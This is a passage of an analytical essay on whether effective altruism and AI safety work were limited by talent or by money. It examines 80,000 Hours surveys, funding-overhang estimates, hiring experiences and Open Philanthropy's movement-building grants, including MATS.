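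Answers to a separate question in 2017 suggest a much smaller imbalance. 80,000 Hours asked how much more good an organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants doubled, adjusted for quality. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. In Todd's elasticities, output would respond about 1.4 times as much to talent as to money. The comparison isn't exact, because doubling the applicants doesn't double the staff and the organisation would still have to pay anyone it hired. But the result is hard to reconcile with a colleague being worth ten times their salary.

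### How far to trust the answers

The samples were so small that a few answers could change the results. In 2017 a single outlier raised the average value of a senior hire, weighted by the size of the organisation, from $4.1 million to $12.8 million. Medians avoid that problem but can still vary widely. The median for a senior hire tripled between 2017 and 2018 even though the average fell slightly, and only 24 people answered the question in the first year and 27 in the second. Some of the rise may come from the new wording, since losing a colleague who already works for you is worse than having had to wait for one. Surveys of this kind have stayed small. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a successor in 2024 had 25 respondents at its main event, and a shorter version sent to other organisations had seven.

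The respondents weren't a sample of AI safety employers either. In 2018 only about eight of the 37 worked at AI companies or at institutes that studied AI risk. 80,000 Hours had opened a discussion of the 2017 results on the EA Forum, where Jacy Reese, who had taken the survey, counted 14 respondents from organisations that worked on effective altruism itself, 12.5 from those concerned with the far future, three from those working on poverty and 1.5 from those working on animals. (He split one organisation between two groups.) Reese mainly objected to the survey's ranking of causes. He thought the choice of organisations had tilted it towards 80,000 Hours' own views. 80,000 Hours' research director replied that the article listed the organisations clearly and that the answers were informative about those groups.

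The same choice affects what the survey can show about money. 80,000 Hours looked for organisations with full-time staff, so it didn't hear from projects that had never raised enough to hire anyone. Four respondents in 2018 worked for Open Philanthropy, which had billions of dollars behind it and was very unlikely to be short of funds. In 2019 the organisers warned that newer and smaller organisations might face different constraints from the established ones that had replied.

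Some respondents also had an interest in the answer. Three worked for 80,000 Hours, whose purpose was to steer people into such jobs, and others led organisations that wanted more applicants. Both articles invited readers to get in touch about working for the organisations in the survey. But charities also want donations, and their leaders could have gained by exaggerating their need for money, so their interests don't clearly explain why they emphasised the need for people.

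80,000 Hours acknowledged a more serious problem, which is that leaders were pricing someone they had already found and trained, while a funder deciding whether to expand a training programme needs to know what the next recruit would be worth. An organisation that hired an excellent researcher after a year of searching might refuse $3 million to part with her, even if the best remaining applicant is worth only slightly more than his salary. The phrase "or anyone" also made the question confusing. Leaders were supposed to include what the person would have done for another employer, but some apparently thought only about their own organisation.

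80,000 Hours acknowledged several other weaknesses. Many people had answered quickly, and in 2017 a good number gave 1/x where they meant x on one of the harder questions. Leaders weren't asked to consider what else donors could do with the money, which inflated the figures. The trades concerned extra donations, and leaders would have answered differently about money already in their budgets. 80,000 Hours wrote that it didn't have much confidence in the answers and wouldn't recommend changing one's views much because of them. It later corrected how it had talked about talent gaps.

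It did, however, say that the similar results in 2017 and 2018 were a reason for more confidence in the earlier survey. That seems too generous. Many of the same organisations took part both times, and the authors suspected that reading the 2017 results had influenced people's answers in 2018, so the second survey adds only a little evidence to the first.

Leaders' ratings of their constraints are probably better evidence than the dollar values they put on staff, because they know more about which of their problems is worse than about what a colleague is worth. They consistently rated talent as a bigger constraint than funding. But when the 2019 survey asked about other constraints, they most often mentioned a lack of managers and the difficulty of absorbing new staff. One leader could have hired more researchers if better supervision had been available for them.

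The 2017 article also warned that many organisations working on effective altruism itself could run short of money within five years if they kept growing at the same rate and didn't find new donors. Their budgets had been growing by more than 50% a year. 80,000 Hours had surveyed 22 donors who supported such organisations, and it expected their giving to grow by 28% a year.

### $46 billion

In 2021 Todd returned to his forecast and compared the growth of money with the growth of people. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from around $10 billion in 2015. He calculated the growth as 37% a year, which treats the period as five years. Over the six years from mid-2015 to mid-2021, the rate is closer to 29%. He estimated that donors actually gave about $420 million a year, a little under 1% of the amount committed.

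Estimates of the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and FTX's founders accounted for 85% of the $46 billion in committed money. 80,000 Hours took the *Forbes* estimate of Moskovitz's wealth and assumed that he would give away 90% of it, which came to $22.5 billion. It counted another $16.5 billion from FTX's founders, based on what investors had recently paid for shares in the company. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash, and that its founders would push the price down if they tried to sell much of their stake. He said the $46 billion could easily be off by $10 billion. That October, in the 80,000 Hours talk *The growth of effective altruism*, he said his funding figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

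The count of people was at least as uncertain. Researchers used an annual survey of the movement, dividing the number of respondents who described themselves as engaged by an estimated response rate. They estimated that rate by checking how many members of a group of known size, such as the staff of one organisation, had taken part. In 2019 about 900 respondents said they were highly engaged, and an estimated response rate of 40% gave a total of roughly 2,300. A broader definition of engagement gave 6,500. Todd put the broader group at 7,400 in 2020, an increase of 14%. The increase came from a lower estimate of the response rate, since about the same number of respondents called themselves engaged in both years. Todd's other methods gave growth of between zero and 30% a year.

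He then compared the cost of employing these people with the income donors' capital could provide. He thought donors could spend 2% of that capital a year indefinitely. If they employed 30% of the people at $100,000 each, any income left over would be a funding overhang, meaning money beyond what the available people and projects could use well. He called his inputs "semi-made-up". The last column below repeats his calculation without the FTX money, which was gone by the end of 2022.

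| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $33.5 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million | $670 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million | $445 million |

On Todd's assumptions, the overhang would have more than tripled even if FTX had never existed. But this result depends heavily on the 30% figure. The number of people donors employ depends on how many jobs they fund, as well as on how many people are good enough. The calculation doesn't separate people no employer wanted from people an employer wanted but couldn't afford. It also includes only salaries, while much of the movement's giving went to things like malaria nets.

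Todd's other comparison was less decisive. He valued a committed person's work at $50,000 to $500,000 a year for another 20 years, or $1 million to $10 million per person. For 7,400 people, that comes to between $7.4 billion and $74 billion, with a central guess of about $20 billion. The $46 billion in funding was probably worth more than the labour, but the top of the labour range is well above it.

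Todd's 2015 forecast that money would outgrow people came true, but largely because a few investments did extraordinarily well, which wasn't among the reasons he had given. Open Philanthropy quickly increased its giving from around $30 million a year to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then deliberately held its giving steady for several years while it assessed its progress and hired staff. Todd had thought the number of people might be catching up between 2017 and 2019, but the boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies in 2020 and 2021 changed his mind.

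These figures cover all of effective altruism, so they are weaker evidence about AI safety than they seem. Todd saw the overhang mainly in work on the long-run future, which includes AI safety, and in building the movement. He was less sure about global health. But he showed in his October talk that global health received a large share of the money, while AI was near the top of the list for the most engaged people. By that measure, AI safety had more people per dollar than the movement as a whole. Todd thought this made sense, because global health charities could hire capable outsiders, whereas alignment had no established field to hire from. He had also estimated in early 2020 that donors concerned with the long-run future gave about 3% of their capital a year. The median leader in a survey that year recommended the same rate for the movement, so it wasn't obvious that these donors were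 spending too slowly.

Todd concluded that the field most needed people who could put large sums to use: researchers with ideas for big projects, founders and managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. He would typically have given up one well-suited person of this kind only for a donor of more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. He thought more junior staff were valuable too, but far more people wanted those jobs than could get them. He estimated from 80,000 Hours' job board that about 240 supporting jobs opened each year across its top problem areas. Perhaps 1,000 engaged people early in their careers were looking for one.

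## If people were scarce, why were so many applicants turned away?

In the 2017 and 2018 surveys, leaders of effective altruist organisations valued a recent junior hire at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a senior one at millions. Yet those organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people over the previous year, and they sometimes rejected applicants who looked well qualified. Readers asked why organisations that valued hires so highly would turn such applicants away.

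80,000 Hours replied in 2018 with several possible explanations. It acknowledged that the survey answers might be wrong, but it mainly argued that a colleague who is already trained and trusted is worth much more than the next hire.

For example, suppose a director would refuse $1 million to part with her analyst. To find a second one, she would have to use senior staff time that she values at $300,000. There is a 50% chance that the new analyst turns out as good as the first. Otherwise the hire fails and does $200,000 worth of damage to the team. Leaving salaries aside, the search is worth

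0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $200,000 − $300,000 = $100,000

That is a tenth of what the existing analyst is worth. If the chance of success were 40%, the search wouldn't be worth starting.

Some of the other explanations are compatible with a real shortage of people. An employer may need someone who has a rare ability, gets on with colleagues and shares the organisation's unusual moral views, and few people meet all three conditions. If more such people applied, the employer would hire them.

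Employers may instead have lacked the capacity to train new staff or a way to identify good applicants. The organisations in the survey had fewer than 30 staff each, and many hired slowly on purpose because every newcomer needs training and supervision. A group that limits itself to three hires a year gains a lot from a better third candidate, but it will reject the fourth however good they are. Some applicants could do the job but have no way of proving it. In these cases, if the number of good applicants doubled, most of the additional ones would be rejected.

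Commenters weren't fully satisfied. One argued that someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give should use a lower figure than the survey's, since the employer had yet to pay for their training. The 80,000 Hours employee who wrote the survey question guessed that an employer had paid about half the costs by the time it made an offer. He added that donations used to hire new staff have to cover these costs too. The commenter answered that organisations which couldn't grow faster would spend extra donations on something else, such as higher salaries or grants to other groups. The commenter had the stronger argument, because 80,000 Hours itself had said that so few people got jobs because organisations grew slowly. The employee agreed that the question's wording had probably been a mistake.

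### A year of applications

In February 2019, someone using a pseudonym posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. They had ranked 16th among around 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. They had applied for 20 positions in twelve months without getting an offer.

Seventeen of the applications failed, and the applicant abandoned the other three. About five seem to have reached the final stage, including one for chief of staff to William MacAskill, which ended after a two-day trial. The most time-consuming application, for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test, a sample task that employers use to judge applicants. The listed hours total about 300, or 15 per application, and the applicant thought that including the time spent finding positions and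 looking into visas would roughly double the total. Employers paid for some of the time in four cases.

The applicant had come away from several conferences, conversations with dozens of people and most of 80,000 Hours' advice thinking that these organisations were desperate for staff and that a job would be easy to get. 80,000 Hours sent emails about jobs at these organisations, but never about a job in biosecurity, which the applicant considered about as valuable. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job-search frustrations*, a response from April 2019, likewise connected the applicant's optimism with talk of "talent gaps".

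Other applicants described their own experiences in reply. One had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, which had worsened their depression and anxiety. Another spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and won a place on the same Future of Humanity Institute programme. This person could spend that long because they had savings and could have moved back in with their parents, and they worried that the process was losing people who couldn't. A third spent about 70 hours, got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism and thought the employers had treated them fairly.

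People who have had a bad experience are more likely to write about it, so these accounts can't show how common it was. One commenter pointed out that scientists with doctorates often spend months looking for work and may apply for more than 50 professorships. The account is also only indirect evidence about AI safety, because none of the 20 positions was for technical safety research, though one involved managing projects for an AI governance group. Still, it shows that a capable person could follow the available advice closely and badly misjudge their chances.

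### Open Philanthropy's hiring round

An employer gave better evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, told the applicant that there was plenty of talent but that Open Philanthropy was bad at using it. He gave the details in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019).

More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims. After three work tests and an interview, Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of those 12, plus one person whose tests were so good that a trial seemed unnecessary.

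Muehlhauser gave two reasons for hiring so few. Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into the trial. It also had too little training material. Much of the work was new, so there were no finished examples of what was wanted, and he thought it could take years to produce them. He suspected that several of the people it turned down could do very well there in future.

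If it takes two months of working with someone to judge them, a strong résumé is weak evidence that they can do the job. Some of the hundred people who looked qualified for the five jobs would have failed however good the training was, and nobody knows how many. The round shows that Open Philanthropy, which had plenty of money, couldn't have solved its problem just by attracting more applicants like the ones it had.

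### From "talent" to particular skills

By then 80,000 Hours had changed how it talked about the problem. In November 2018, when the anonymous applicant was most of the way through their year of applications, Todd published an article listing nine misconceptions about "talent gaps". In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its 2015 article warning that the page might mislead anyone who hadn't also read the clarifications.

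80,000 Hours now argued that a shortage of people tends to mean jobs are harder to get, because employers often struggle to fill a job that requires an unusual combination of skills, which most applicants won't have. The opposite belief was the most important misconception for AI safety. One of 80,000 Hours' examples was "disentanglement research", which is working out what the important questions are in a field that hasn't yet agreed on them, and someone with excellent grades may have no gift for it.

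80,000 Hours also said that people wrongly equated working on a problem with working at an effective altruist nonprofit. It argued that universities, governments and companies could absorb far more people, and philanthropists wouldn't have to pay their salaries. It traced the shortage to the arrival of Open Philanthropy and other large funders in these fields from 2014 onwards, because their money created jobs faster than people could learn to do them.

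This claim was much easier to defend but harder to test, because however many able people an employer rejects, one can always say that they lacked the specific skills. *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained*, a sceptical essay from March 2020, therefore asked for named organisations that had been hiring actively and couldn't find suitable people. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that the number of applicants isn't very informative, because the best may be far better than the rest and the employer might have liked to hire more. The sceptic agreed about the initial number but thought the number still in contention after several rounds was a better measure, and cited that number at Open Philanthropy as evidence against a shortage of general researchers. The sceptic did accept two examples of a shortage, disentanglement research and AI policy work in the United States. The second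 seemed clear because the US Defense Department's new Joint AI Center was reportedly looking to hire up to 200 people.

A related essay, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, quotes Peter Hurford of the research group Rethink Priorities, who had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. But a programme for charity founders filled only 17 of its roughly 20 places. Neither Rethink Priorities nor the programme was an AI safety employer.

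Joey Savoie, the founder of the global poverty group Charity Science, had argued in 2018 that people disagreed because they were talking about different causes. He estimated that work on poverty could use only about ten more people from the effective altruism movement but lacked around $86 million, or 1,720 donors giving $50,000 a year each. For AI, he estimated a shortage of about 50 people, though he was especially unsure of that figure, and saw little need for money because some projects were even turning large funders away. His estimate shows that people could call a field talent-constrained when it was short of only about 50 people, while a single hiring round could attract many times that number of applicants.

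Savoie himself mostly had trouble hiring senior staff. When he described this in *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, commenters suspected that his salaries were the problem. He replied that he had tried paying between $10,000 and $50,000 without seeing any improvement in the candidates he cared about, but he had never advertised a job at $50,000. He guessed that advertising $50,000 to $100,000 would bring more applicants, but still only zero to two he would consider hiring.

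### What 200 applicants can show

Suppose ten AI safety organisations each have the money and management to hire one more researcher. The same 200 people apply to all ten, so the organisations receive 2,000 applications. The table shows what happens if four of the 200 can do the work, and if 40 can.

| | 4 suitable people | 40 suitable people |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled | 4 | 10 |
| Posts left empty | 6 | 0 |
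| Suitable people without a post | 0 | 30 |
| Unsuitable people turned away | 196 | 160 |
| Hires per 100 applications | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If there are ten posts and four suitable people, the field is short of people. A fifth would get a job immediately, and money for an eleventh post would achieve nothing. If there are 40 suitable people, the field is short of posts. Another would join the 30 already waiting, while an eleventh post would put one of them to work.

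Most applicants would have the same experience whether people or money were scarce, since nearly everyone would get ten rejections either way. The acceptance rate is lower when people are scarce, because employers leave posts empty. We can distinguish the two shortages only by checking whether posts stay empty and whether employers turn away suitable people.

The example also shows why even a real shortage is a poor reason to encourage everybody to apply. If 200 more people with the same mix of abilities joined the first group of applicants, employers would gain four researchers and turn away another 196 people. At 15 hours per application, applying to all ten organisations would take the 200 people a total of 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work.

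An unnamed commenter on 80,000 Hours' explanations made a similar distinction between senior and junior jobs. He thought organisations would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage operations without much help, but had far more good junior applicants than they could supervise. He worried about a young consultant who hears that the movement needs good people, gives up a promising career and ends up applying for job after job. He suggested that employers publish the number of applicants for each post, as the anonymous applicant later did. *The career and the community* (2019) went further and advised most people in the movement to spend their first few working years wherever they could best build skills, connections and a reputation.

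### Judging people or supervising them

If 40 people can do the work and donors can fund 40 posts, why would only ten exist? Two explanations became popular between 2019 and 2021.

Toon Alfrink argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) that funders didn't have enough staff to judge proposals. He first posted it anonymously to avoid harming projects that might need money from the funders he was criticising. He wrote that billions of dollars were available and many capable people were looking for work, and estimated that at least 10 to 20 new organisations wanted funding to hire them. He suspected that funders often couldn't find out in time whether these organisations were good enough, so they declined or gave the money to an established group instead.

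His evidence was mostly anecdotal. One funder told a new organisation that it relied heavily on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project. Another new organisation approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays. At one point the fourth funder said it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

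If Alfrink was right, one would expect long delays, funders who defer to one another, and a strong advantage for applicants the funder already knows. One would also expect some rejected projects to turn out as well as the funded ones. A funder who believed him should hire and train more grantmakers, or pay outside experts to review proposals, rather than recruit more applicants, which would only lengthen the queue.

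Grantmakers partly disagreed. Denise Melchin, who helped manage a fund for projects that build the effective altruism movement, received fewer applications than she expected and had time to investigate more. Her fund supported about a quarter of the applications it received, and she was reasonably confident that about half weren't good enough. She thought potential founders needed mentoring and encouragement to start projects. A year later she was still getting only about 12 applications a round. But her fund didn't specialise in AI safety, and she said other areas might differ.

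Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought Alfrink was roughly on the right track. Funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and the remaining projects took more work. Someone might have a vague idea and need help to sharpen it, find a team and plan the project. Zabel thought the movement needed more experienced people who could both judge projects and advise them. She also suspected that lowering the bar would do harm.

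Another commenter said senior experts' time was the scarcest resource for evaluating AI alignment proposals, because grantmakers often had to ask them for advice. If so, hiring more grantmakers would help less than Alfrink hoped. Someone else objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the businesses they back and rely largely on judging the founders. That comparison is weaker for research, since a company's sales eventually show whether the investor was right.

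Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, put more weight on the people who would have to work with newcomers. In *Dealing with network constraints* (2019), which he wrote after reading the applicant's account, he argued that new projects often needed only reasonably competent people, but had no time for a proper hiring round and recruited people they knew. This contradicts 80,000 Hours' emphasis on rare skills, at least for very young organisations. By the time of *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards* (2021), he thought management was probably the tightest constraint, with mentorship close behind. A manager decides what an organisation needs to do and who should do it. A mentor helps someone learn skills and understand the field well enough to use them. (The "wizards" were respected people who persuade others to be more ambitious. Arnold had tried to check how much they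 mattered and had got no clear answer.)

If managers and mentors are scarce, employers will turn down people they know to be good, and hire quickly when they find someone who needs little supervision. Paying for more grantmakers wouldn't help much, because they would approve people whom nobody had time to guide. A funder should instead pay for managers or relieve good mentors of other work. Arnold expected this to be slow, because mentoring newcomers took the best mentors away from other valuable work, and today's students would take years to become mentors. One reader was more hopeful. He had seen many people mentor well when a programme matched them with a student and stop when the programme ended, which suggests that more programmes could help fairly soon.

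We can test the two explanations by looking at cases where someone the employer trusts vouches for a candidate. The candidate should then get the job if the difficulty is judging people. If the difficulty is supervising them, the employer will still turn the candidate down, even while agreeing that the candidate is good.

Open Philanthropy's hiring round gives some support to both explanations. It needed two months to assess people, which fits Alfrink's account, and it lacked training materials, which fits Arnold's. About 90% of the 58 people who did best on its work tests had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks. Staff graded the tests without knowing who had written them, which guarded against favouritism towards familiar people, but Muehlhauser thought one test might have given an unfair advantage to people who already knew certain ideas.

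According to *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021), many organisations and funders would have supported more researchers if they could trust them to do good work without much training or vetting. The same experienced people often had to do both the training and the vetting, so the time a senior researcher spent assessing applicants left her less time to supervise new hires.

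## What spending did the claim of a talent shortage justify?

In 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, leaders valued an additional technical safety researcher as much as a $2.5 million donation, at the median. At that value, a $3 million summer programme that introduced 100 students to AI safety would pay for itself even if only two of them became researchers because of it. Anyone who believed that figure and thought donors had money to spare had a reason to pay for a lot of recruitment.

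Benjamin Todd made a similar argument about effective altruism as a whole in October 2021. In a talk that 80,000 Hours published, he said donors were spending about $400 million a year and needed to reach more than $1 billion. He argued that either the community had to grow massively or its members had to start projects that could use far more money. He wanted more people to work on movement building to find the researchers, founders and managers he thought were missing.

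The argument can fail in several places. Some of the students might have entered the field anyway. Others may have abilities that employers can already find easily. A few may be exactly what the field needs and still find nobody with the money or time to employ them. Write N for the number of students, a for the share who decide to work on AI safety because of the programme, q for the share of those who have the scarce abilities, e for the share of those whom somebody can employ, and V for the value of one such researcher, measured in donations. The programme is then worth

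N × a × q × e × V

If the programme has 100 students, and a is 0.2, q is 0.25 and e is 0.5, it adds 2.5 researchers, worth $6.25 million, or about twice its cost. If each of the three shares is half as large, it adds about 0.3 researchers, worth about $780,000. So a funder who overestimates each share by a factor of two overestimates the programme's value by a factor of eight.

V was also uncertain, and it depends on how much money the field has. If donors lost so much of their wealth that a dollar did three times as much good elsewhere, the same researcher would be worth about $830,000. The 2.5 researchers would then be worth $2.1 million, which is less than the programme cost, even though the students were just as good.

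### Open Philanthropy's movement-building grants

Claire Zabel applied this kind of reasoning to a fast-growing budget. From early 2019 she ran the Open Philanthropy team that tried to enlarge the longtermist community, people who give priority to protecting humanity's long-run future. According to Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), the team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, then more than $65 million in the first ten weeks of 2022. Over the same period, the team grew from one person to four.

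Zabel said that, in her experience, most of the relevant projects were "bottlenecked by the dearth of aligned people who are good fits". By "aligned" she meant that they shared longtermist aims. She also thought there was plenty of money but too few grantmakers working to direct it. Her own team had more ideas for grants than it had time to carry out.

Before the new money arrived, she had spent much of her time judging whether proposals were good enough to fund. As the amount available rose, the standard for the last dollar spent fell, and she expected most of the grants she had been making to meet it easily. Further evaluation was therefore unlikely to change her decisions, so her team did less of it and spent more time creating programmes people could apply to, including undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding and grants for developing university courses.

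The team also began to judge some of these programmes by results per hour of work, having previously looked mainly at results per dollar. Zabel compared the scholarships, which use mostly money, with 80,000 Hours' career advice, which is also meant to get people into more useful careers but takes a lot of advisers' time.

For example, suppose that each career change requires $20,000 and 40 hours of skilled staff time through advice, or $60,000 and 10 hours through scholarships. The scholarships cost $40,000 more but save 30 hours, so they are the better choice if an hour is worth more than $1,333. Todd said he would typically give up a well-suited person only for a donor of more than $3 million a year. Over 2,000 working hours a year, that is $1,500 an hour, just enough to favour the scholarships. If the true value is half Todd's figure, the advice is better. Zabel acknowledged that she didn't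 have a rate she trusted for converting hours into dollars. She also thought many of the scholarships were worth funding even counting only their cost in money, because 80,000 Hours' advisers couldn't absorb much more funding.

Her evidence that the grants brought in additional people came mainly from people's own accounts. Enough people doing work that her advisers considered promising said that projects the team funded had helped them significantly, and some said so without being asked about particular projects. These accounts are useful, but people can easily overestimate how much a programme changed their path, especially if they enjoyed it. A funder also learns little from them about people whom the programmes attracted but nobody hired.

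Past results are also difficult to use as a justification for expansion. A new scholarship scheme has no record, and its students may differ from those who joined a small reading group in 2018, so Zabel's reasonable view that evaluating a grantee for the fifth time would teach her less than the first does not apply to it. She estimated that the best tenth of her team's grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among grants good enough to fund. The average result of the earlier grants was therefore a poor guide to what the next $10 million would achieve.

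Zabel saw some of these risks. She worried that her team would favour projects with impressive numbers over slower work with a few exceptional people. She noted that there were still many more applicants than jobs, although employers were competing for the most promising candidates. She also said she would become much more pessimistic about the work if the community's growth didn't start to pick up within a year or two.

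Of the team's grants based on this argument, the one for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, least resembled ordinary recruitment. Open Philanthropy committed most of the money in November 2021 so that what is now the Effective Ventures Foundation could use the house for workshops and conferences. Zabel later wrote on the EA Forum that work on existential risk had seemed to have a "funding overhang", and that her team was looking for ways to spend money that would lead more people to dedicate their careers to that work. In a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them.

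Zabel's team expected the house to keep most of its value, so it put the real cost in the low millions. Renting a venue often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event. If the real cost was $3 million, the saved rent would cover it after 30 to 100 events, not counting running costs. Zabel was also on the board of the foundation that received the grant. She said that large funders commonly take such seats and that she wasn't paid for hers. But the seat meant she had a duty to the grantee while investigating its grant.

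### Students, courses and fellowships

Funders were usually less explicit about their reasons. When they announced a grant, they said what it would pay for, but readers had to infer why the funder thought the field needed it.

Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $1.5 million over two years to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where MATS began, for student fellowships, research, career development and a speaker series. It described the purpose as educating students about global catastrophic risks, in a description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy added $210,000 for summer fellows' stipends, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Zabel investigated that grant, so her general view that people were scarce probably influenced it, but the description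 doesn't mention a shortage.

MATS grew out of this group, where some students wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave an initial $250,000 in 2019. The first grants under the MATS name came in November 2021 and totalled $195,000, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*. Funding for the second cohort, in April 2022, was $1,008,127, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*. Open Philanthropy then recommended $2,047,268 for the third cohort, more than ten times the amount for the first. In October 2022 it also gave $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a version of MATS in London, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022).

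Open Philanthropy said that the second and third cohorts would give "talented scholars" talks, workshops and research mentorship, and connect them with alignment researchers in Berkeley. It didn't say that the field lacked researchers. One could justify the same grants by saying that good students lacked money and mentors, which is nearly the opposite of a talent shortage.

The organisers of MATS chose all five of its first fellows from the first AI safety course that Effective Altruism Cambridge ran, which later became BlueDot Impact. The fellows spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. Ryan Kidd, who was one of the five and now helps run MATS, described this pilot on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*. In her March 2022 update, Zabel mentioned the Cambridge course and university AI safety groups as the kind of work she would like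 to expand. It was one of several areas on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more. In this case the funder did connect the course with a shortage of people, though she was describing future spending.

University groups also received money indirectly. In one grant, Open Philanthropy gave $4,929,000 to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which passes money on to community-building projects. Open Philanthropy's list of grants shows this as a single payment, so a donor would have to ask the fund which groups received the money.

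The FTX Future Fund spent on even younger people. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to promising high-school students and ran a summer programme for them. The fund's grants database also included $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, which taught students about machine learning safety. The fund said its main objective for 2022 was to test new ways of giving money away, such as letting many outside people recommend grants. The Atlas grant fits well with a belief that talent was scarce, but the fund's stated aim would also explain why it made large and unusual grants quickly.

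The table separates the grants by the reason the funder gave.

| Grants | Amount | Did the funder cite a lack of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's movement-building programme, 2019 to March 2022 | More than $168 million | Yes |
| Wytham Abbey, November 2021 | Low millions, allowing for resale | It cited spare money and the wish to draw people into careers |
| Stanford student education and summer fellowships | $1.71 million | No, the link is inferred |
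| First three MATS cohorts | $3.25 million | No, the link is inferred |
| MATS in London, October 2022 | $457,380 | The link is inferred |
| Atlas Fellowship, 2022 | $5 million | No, the link is inferred |

The rows may overlap, because the movement-building total may include some of the smaller grants. Zabel's statement covers by far the largest sum, but it explains a programme in general terms and doesn't show that a lack of people was the reason for any particular grant.

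### How much of the money went to field-building?

The amount depends mostly on whether money for the longtermist community counts as money for AI safety. For 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on AI safety, and Zabel's team committed another $17 million to the community. For 2022, the funders' grant databases list about $117 million for AI safety: roughly $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and $32 million from the FTX Future Fund up to August. Zabel's team had committed another $65 million to the community by early March.

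The second and third MATS cohorts, MATS in London and the ML Safety Scholars Program account for about $4 million of the $117 million, assuming the grant for the third cohort was made in 2022. The next table shows field-building's share under three definitions.

| What counts as field-building for AI safety | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI safety training grants named above | Under 1% | 3% |
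| Those and half of Open Philanthropy's movement-building money | 18% | 24% |
| Those and all of Open Philanthropy's movement-building money | 30% | 38% |

The first row is too low because it leaves out every training grant not named here. The last row is too high as a measure of AI safety alone because the community also worked on pandemics and other risks. But its 2022 figure is lowered by comparing only ten weeks of movement-building grants with a whole year of most other giving. The half in the middle row is an assumption, though about half is plausible because AI was near the top of the causes for the most engaged people.

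The available estimate for a third year, 2020, is too wide to help much. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million would go to reducing AI risk that year. Open Philanthropy's $26 million for the movement in 2020 would be between 34% and 72% of the combined total.

The funders' own categories make it harder to tell how much they spent on bringing people into the field. Open Philanthropy filed the money for the Infrastructure Fund under capacity building, its name for field-building, but filed MATS in London under risks from advanced AI. A total of the grants labelled as capacity building would therefore miss part of the funding for MATS, the best-known training programme. Spending on MATS is also hard to divide between training and research, since its fellows do both at once. If a fellow writes a useful paper and then leaves the field,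 the grant has funded research but has not recruited that person.

Any single percentage for these years therefore needs to be given with its definition. The growth is clearer, as Open Philanthropy's movement-building commitments rose about three and a half times between 2019 and 2021, and it committed more in ten weeks of 2022 than in all of 2021. Zabel warned, however, that unusually large grants accounted for some of the rise and that some of the money was for others to regrant later.

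### Free spending and its critics

By the spring of 2022 some members of the movement were uncomfortable with how much money it had. One, who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, found it surreal to consider applying for a salary five times as high (*I feel anxious that there is all this money around*). The best-known criticism, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 12 April 2022), described student groups that paid for weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats.

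Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but his first worry was how it looked. People had asked him whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of charitable money, and whether effective altruists really thought the best way to help the world was to send privileged students to a rented house for the weekend. He was answering such questions more often than objections to the movement's ideas. Some came from committed members, and one student who shared the movement's aims might have been more involved if not for such concerns. If spending meant to attract people puts some of them off, the funder has to count them when judging whether it worked.

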